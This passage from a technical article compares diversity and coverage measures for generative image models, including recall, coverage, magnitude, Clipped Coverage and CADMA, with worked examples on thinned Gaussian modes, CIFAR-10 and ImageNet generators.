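Later tests were less favourable to coverage. *TopP&R* (2023), which proposes another pair of precision and recall measures, thinned six of seven Gaussian modes while keeping the sample count constant. Recall did not change, and coverage fell more slowly than the reference line.

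Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, used 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class and k = 10. They ran each kind of removal 20 times, favouring each class twice. Recall and coverage both fell faster when classes disappeared one at a time than when all the classes except the favoured one shrank together. When they shrank together, coverage began to fall only after about 70% of all the images had moved to the favoured class.

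These accounts of coverage agree more than they seem to. Moving 70% of all the images takes 78% from each of the other nine classes, and the formula then gives a coverage of about 0.88 with k = 10. With k = 5, which Naeem and colleagues recommend, it would be about 0.67. A larger k makes coverage less sensitive to thinning because a larger ball is more likely to still contain a generated image.

### Magnitude as an alternative

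Limbeck and colleagues regard the different responses as an error, since they think diversity should fall at the same rate under both kinds of removal. Their alternative is magnitude, an effective number of points. For n samples and a zoom factor t, they build the matrix

Zᵢⱼ = exp(−t‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)

and add up all the entries of its inverse. For two points at a distance d, the result is 2/(1 + exp(−td)). This is close to 1 when t is small, as if the points were one, and close to 2 when t is large. With n points, magnitude ends up close to n.

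Computing magnitude over a range of zoom factors t avoids having to choose a single one. The difference between the real and generated sets is then measured as the area between their magnitude curves. The range ends where the magnitude of the real set reaches at least 95% of the number of points in that set. On CIFAR-10, this area and the magnitude at one fixed t showed the same gradual decline under both kinds of removal.

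Magnitude difference was also tested on five graph datasets. One experiment removed clusters of graphs, and another replaced every graph in a cluster with the cluster's centre, which is an extreme form of within-mode shrinkage. Magnitude difference tracked the growing loss of diversity more closely than recall or coverage, both of which depended heavily on k.

The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that magnitude responds to imbalance, but magnitude is not a replacement for recall because it compares the sizes of two sets and not their positions. A model that swapped five real modes for five invented ones could keep the same magnitude. Limbeck and colleagues advise reading magnitude together with measures such as coverage, and note that it does not yet scale to hundreds of thousands of samples.

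Anyone repeating the test should also use new images of the favoured class rather than copies. Copies add nothing to magnitude, so the score would depend on how many distinct images are left. That number falls at the same rate under both methods, so the agreement would be automatic.

### Fifteen checks on six diversity measures

Measures can also fail tests that don't involve removing modes. Räisä and colleagues turned failures reported in earlier papers, and a few new ones, into 15 checks on artificial distributions. Most of the checks used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples. The team averaged the results over ten repeats and wrote the conditions for passing into code.

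The removal checks use ten Gaussians in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions and remove up to nine of them. To pass, a diversity measure must start near its highest value, end near its lowest and fall by at least 0.2 overall. It must also have fallen by 0.1 by the halfway point when modes are removed one at a time, or by the 95% point when they are thinned. Recall failed the thinning condition, which is lenient enough that a measure could pass without responding to the first 90% of the thinning.

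In the table, integrated β-recall estimates the support with one large sphere instead of many small balls, and recall cover counts a ball as covered only if it contains several samples. The last column shows how many conditions each measure met across the 15 checks.

| Measure | Detects modes removed one at a time | Detects thinning | Close to 1 before any removal | Passes when the model adds invented modes | Conditions met, of 30 |
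|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Yes | No | No | Yes | 9 |
| Coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 13 |
| Integrated β-recall | No | No | No | No | 9 |
| Recall cover | No | Yes | Yes | No | 13 |
| Symmetric recall | Yes | No | No | No | 9 |
| Probabilistic recall | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 10 |

None of the six measures gave consistent values as both datasets grew from 1,000 to 10,000 samples. None reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when up to 1,000 other dimensions were identical, or distinguished rounded numbers from continuous ones. All six also failed the check in which a single wide Gaussian replaced two separate modes.

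Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They advise evaluators to check how dataset size affects their results and whether several suitable measures agree. They advise against recall when robustness to outliers matters. Probabilistic recall is the only diversity measure they recommend when dropped or invented modes matter.

The omission of coverage is surprising, because it was the only measure to meet every condition in the two removal checks. It failed the check with invented modes, in which the model first covers the five modes of the real data and then adds up to five more. Because the total stays at 1,000 samples, the real modes end up with half the samples they had. By the formula above, coverage should then fall from 0.97 to about 0.87, which is right at the limit, since the largest fall allowed was 0.1. Coverage falls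 because the model does produce fewer samples in the real modes, and Salvy and colleagues object to the check for this reason.

They also reran the benchmark with its original code, and seven results changed because the random seeds differ between sessions. Pass and failure counts are therefore too coarse to separate measures with similar totals, but the consistent failures are much stronger evidence.

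### Clipped Coverage

Coverage reacts late to thinning because one generated sample earns a ball full credit. Salvy and colleagues changed this in Clipped Coverage, which gives partial credit:

raw score = (1/N) Σ min(cᵢ/k, 1),

where cᵢ is the number of generated samples in the ball around real sample i. Each ball contains k other real samples, and it earns full credit only if it also contains at least k generated ones. Extra samples earn nothing, so a crowded region can't make up for an empty one.

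The raw score is hard to interpret. Even a perfect model scores only about 0.75 with k = 5, because chance leaves many balls with fewer than five generated samples. The score also doesn't fall in proportion to the share of useless samples. If half of the model's samples are useless, it is about 0.47, more than half of 0.75.

Salvy and colleagues correct both problems with a calculation. Suppose a share x of the generated samples is bad enough to lie outside every ball, and the rest come from the real distribution. The expected raw score then equals that of a perfect model with only (1 − x)M samples, where M is the total number of generated samples. They derive this value exactly for every possible number of good samples. It depends on k and the sample sizes but not on the data. To calibrate a measured raw score, they look up the x that would produce it and report 1 − x. With k = 5, a raw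 score of 0.75 becomes 1 and a raw score of 0.47 becomes 0.5.

A test of Clipped Coverage's calibration on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 images per class in each set, replaced generated images with pictures of noise. Clipped Coverage was the only coverage measure that fell in a straight line as the share of noise grew. This is a fair test of the formula, but the calibration assumes bad samples of exactly this kind.

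Removed modes are a different case because the replacement samples land inside real balls. For the ten modes, with k = 5 and large sets, if nine modes lose half their samples, the shared probability is 0.55 and the expected Clipped Coverage is about 0.57, so the calibration stays fairly accurate under thinning. If five modes disappear, the shared probability is 0.50 but the expected Clipped Coverage is about 0.42. The calibration assumes that the loss is spread evenly over the data, so it overstates a loss concentrated in a few modes. Like coverage, Clipped Coverage falls faster when modes disappear one at a time than when they thin together, but the difference is much smaller for Clipped Coverage.

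On the benchmark of Räisä and colleagues, Clipped Coverage met 14 of the 30 conditions, one more than coverage did. It narrowly failed two others, scoring 0.947 and 0.941 for identical distributions when the score had to be within 0.05 of 1.

Calibration also makes the score easy to overinterpret. The best models of CIFAR-10 and of the FFHQ faces scored about 0.4, which Salvy and colleagues describe as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. They caution that this equivalence is between scores and does not describe the images. A score of 0.4 could come from missing modes, thinned modes, unrealistic images or a mixture of all three.

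### CADMA: one generated sample for each real one

Coverage lets each generated sample count many times, so a few generated samples can cover many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) addresses this problem differently, by letting each generated sample count only once. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, it works as follows.

1. Draw a ball around each real sample that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour. If the radius is larger than the average radius, shrink it to the average, so that outliers don't get huge balls.
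2. Link each real sample to every generated sample in its ball.
3. Choose as many links as possible so that no sample, real or generated, is in more than one chosen link. This is a standard matching problem, and the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm solves it exactly.
4. Divide the number of matched pairs by the number of real samples. This is the coverage score.

Unmatched samples show what kind of loss has occurred. An unmatched real sample is starved if its ball contains generated samples but they are all matched to other real samples, which means the model produces too little in that region. If the ball contains no generated samples, the model misses that real sample completely. An unmatched generated sample inside some real ball is surplus, a sign that the model over-produces that region, while one outside every ball is probably unrealistic. *CADMA* calls the starved share "mode dropping" and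 the surplus share "mode collapse".

The ten-mode example again has 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, and we assume the balls are large enough for samples within a mode to pair up freely. If nine modes lose half their samples, each has 50 generated samples for 100 real ones, and the favoured mode has 550 generated samples. The matching finds 9 × 50 + 100 = 550 pairs, so the score is 0.55, and the starved share and the surplus share are both 0.45. If five modes disappear instead, there are 500 pairs and the score is 0.50. The surplus share is then 0.50, but the starved share is zero because the 500 unmatched real samples all have empty balls. In both cases the score equals the shared probability, and the unmatched real samples show whether modes have lost some or all of their generated samples.

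The balls have to be fairly large for this to work. Even two random halves of the same dataset don't match perfectly at close range, because chance puts more samples from one half in some places. *CADMA* therefore uses k = 70 in most tests, and its scores on CIFAR-10 were stable for k between 40 and 80. Balls this large probably miss fine detail, since a ball around a sample from a mode with fewer than 70 real samples can reach into neighbouring modes. Matching adds only about 1% to the computing time.

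### How large the errors were

*CADMA* compares nine measures in four tests. One test removes samples from six of seven Gaussian modes, and another removes them from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 2,500 images per class in each set. The other two tests replace good samples with outliers. In one of these, six CIFAR-10 classes serve as the real data, and images of the other four gradually replace the generated images of those six. In every test, the target value falls linearly with the number of good samples lost. The table gives the average distance from the target for seven of the measures.

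| Measure | Gaussians, thinned | Gaussians, outliers | CIFAR-10, thinned | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Symmetric recall | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.191 |
| Probabilistic recall | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Recall cover | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
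| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| CADMA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

An error of 0.2 is very large on this scale. In the first test the target falls from 1 to 1/7, so a useless measure that always returned 0.57 would have an average error of about 0.2. Recall and coverage did no better against this target.

But the target is unfair to recall. A perfect detector of support would stay at 1 throughout the thinning and drop only at the last step, so its error would be about 0.4 and it would rank below every measure in the table. One of recall's flaws may even have lowered its error, since in high dimensions recall often starts well below 1, closer to the middle of the target line. The thinning tests show that recall does not measure lost probability, but they give no evidence about how well it detects modes that have gone.

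The gap between CADMA and Clipped Coverage is too small to show reliably which is better. Clipped Coverage was slightly better in one of the four tests, and the table doesn't show how much the errors vary between runs. The inventors of CADMA also designed the comparison, and they examined the choice of k on CIFAR-10, which two of the tests use. Both measures clearly track a loss of probability better than plain coverage does, but ranking them would require an independent comparison.

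### What a test with real images leaves out

In the thinning tests, every "generated" image is a real photograph, so realism stays perfect while diversity falls. In trained models, realism and diversity usually change together, so a measure that passes the tests can still give misleading results. Salvy and colleagues found that moderate truncation of a StyleGAN bedroom model raised Clipped Coverage, even though truncation reduces variety, because common kinds of bedroom became better covered. The score fell only under stronger truncation.

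CADMA's main score has the same weakness, but the real images it misses and the generated images that fall outside every ball help explain it. *CADMA* evaluated 11 ImageNet generators, using 25,000 real and 25,000 generated images for each and k = 20. The table shows four of them. The shares of missed real images and of generated images outside every ball follow by subtraction.

| Model | Matched | Real images: starved | Real images: missed | Generated images: surplus | Generated images: outside every ball |
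|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.127 | 0.042 | 0.172 |
| DiT with strong guidance | 0.826 | 0.035 | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| ADM | 0.492 | 0.308 | 0.200 | 0.027 | 0.481 |
| BigGAN | 0.461 | 0.180 | 0.359 | 0.113 | 0.426 |

Guidance raised the matched share of DiT from 0.786 to 0.826, although it too reduces variety. The share of DiT's images outside every ball fell from 17% to 3%, so many more images were available for matching. Most of these additional images fell where the model already produced enough, and the surplus more than tripled. The share of real images that the model missed completely also rose slightly. Looking only at the main score would lead an evaluator to conclude that guidance had improved diversity.

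ADM and BigGAN have similar main scores for different reasons. Almost half of ADM's images lie outside every ball, which by itself limits the matched share to 0.52. Its large starved share therefore mostly reflects unrealistic images rather than overproduction of some modes at the expense of others. BigGAN also produces many unrealistic images, but it misses 36% of the real images completely, compared with 20% for ADM, and has four times as much surplus.

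The individual leftover images can be more useful than the totals. *CADMA* found that a StyleGAN-XL model of CIFAR-10 generated too many red cars and too few birds resembling ostriches. The real images that the model missed completely included roosters and old-fashioned aircraft.
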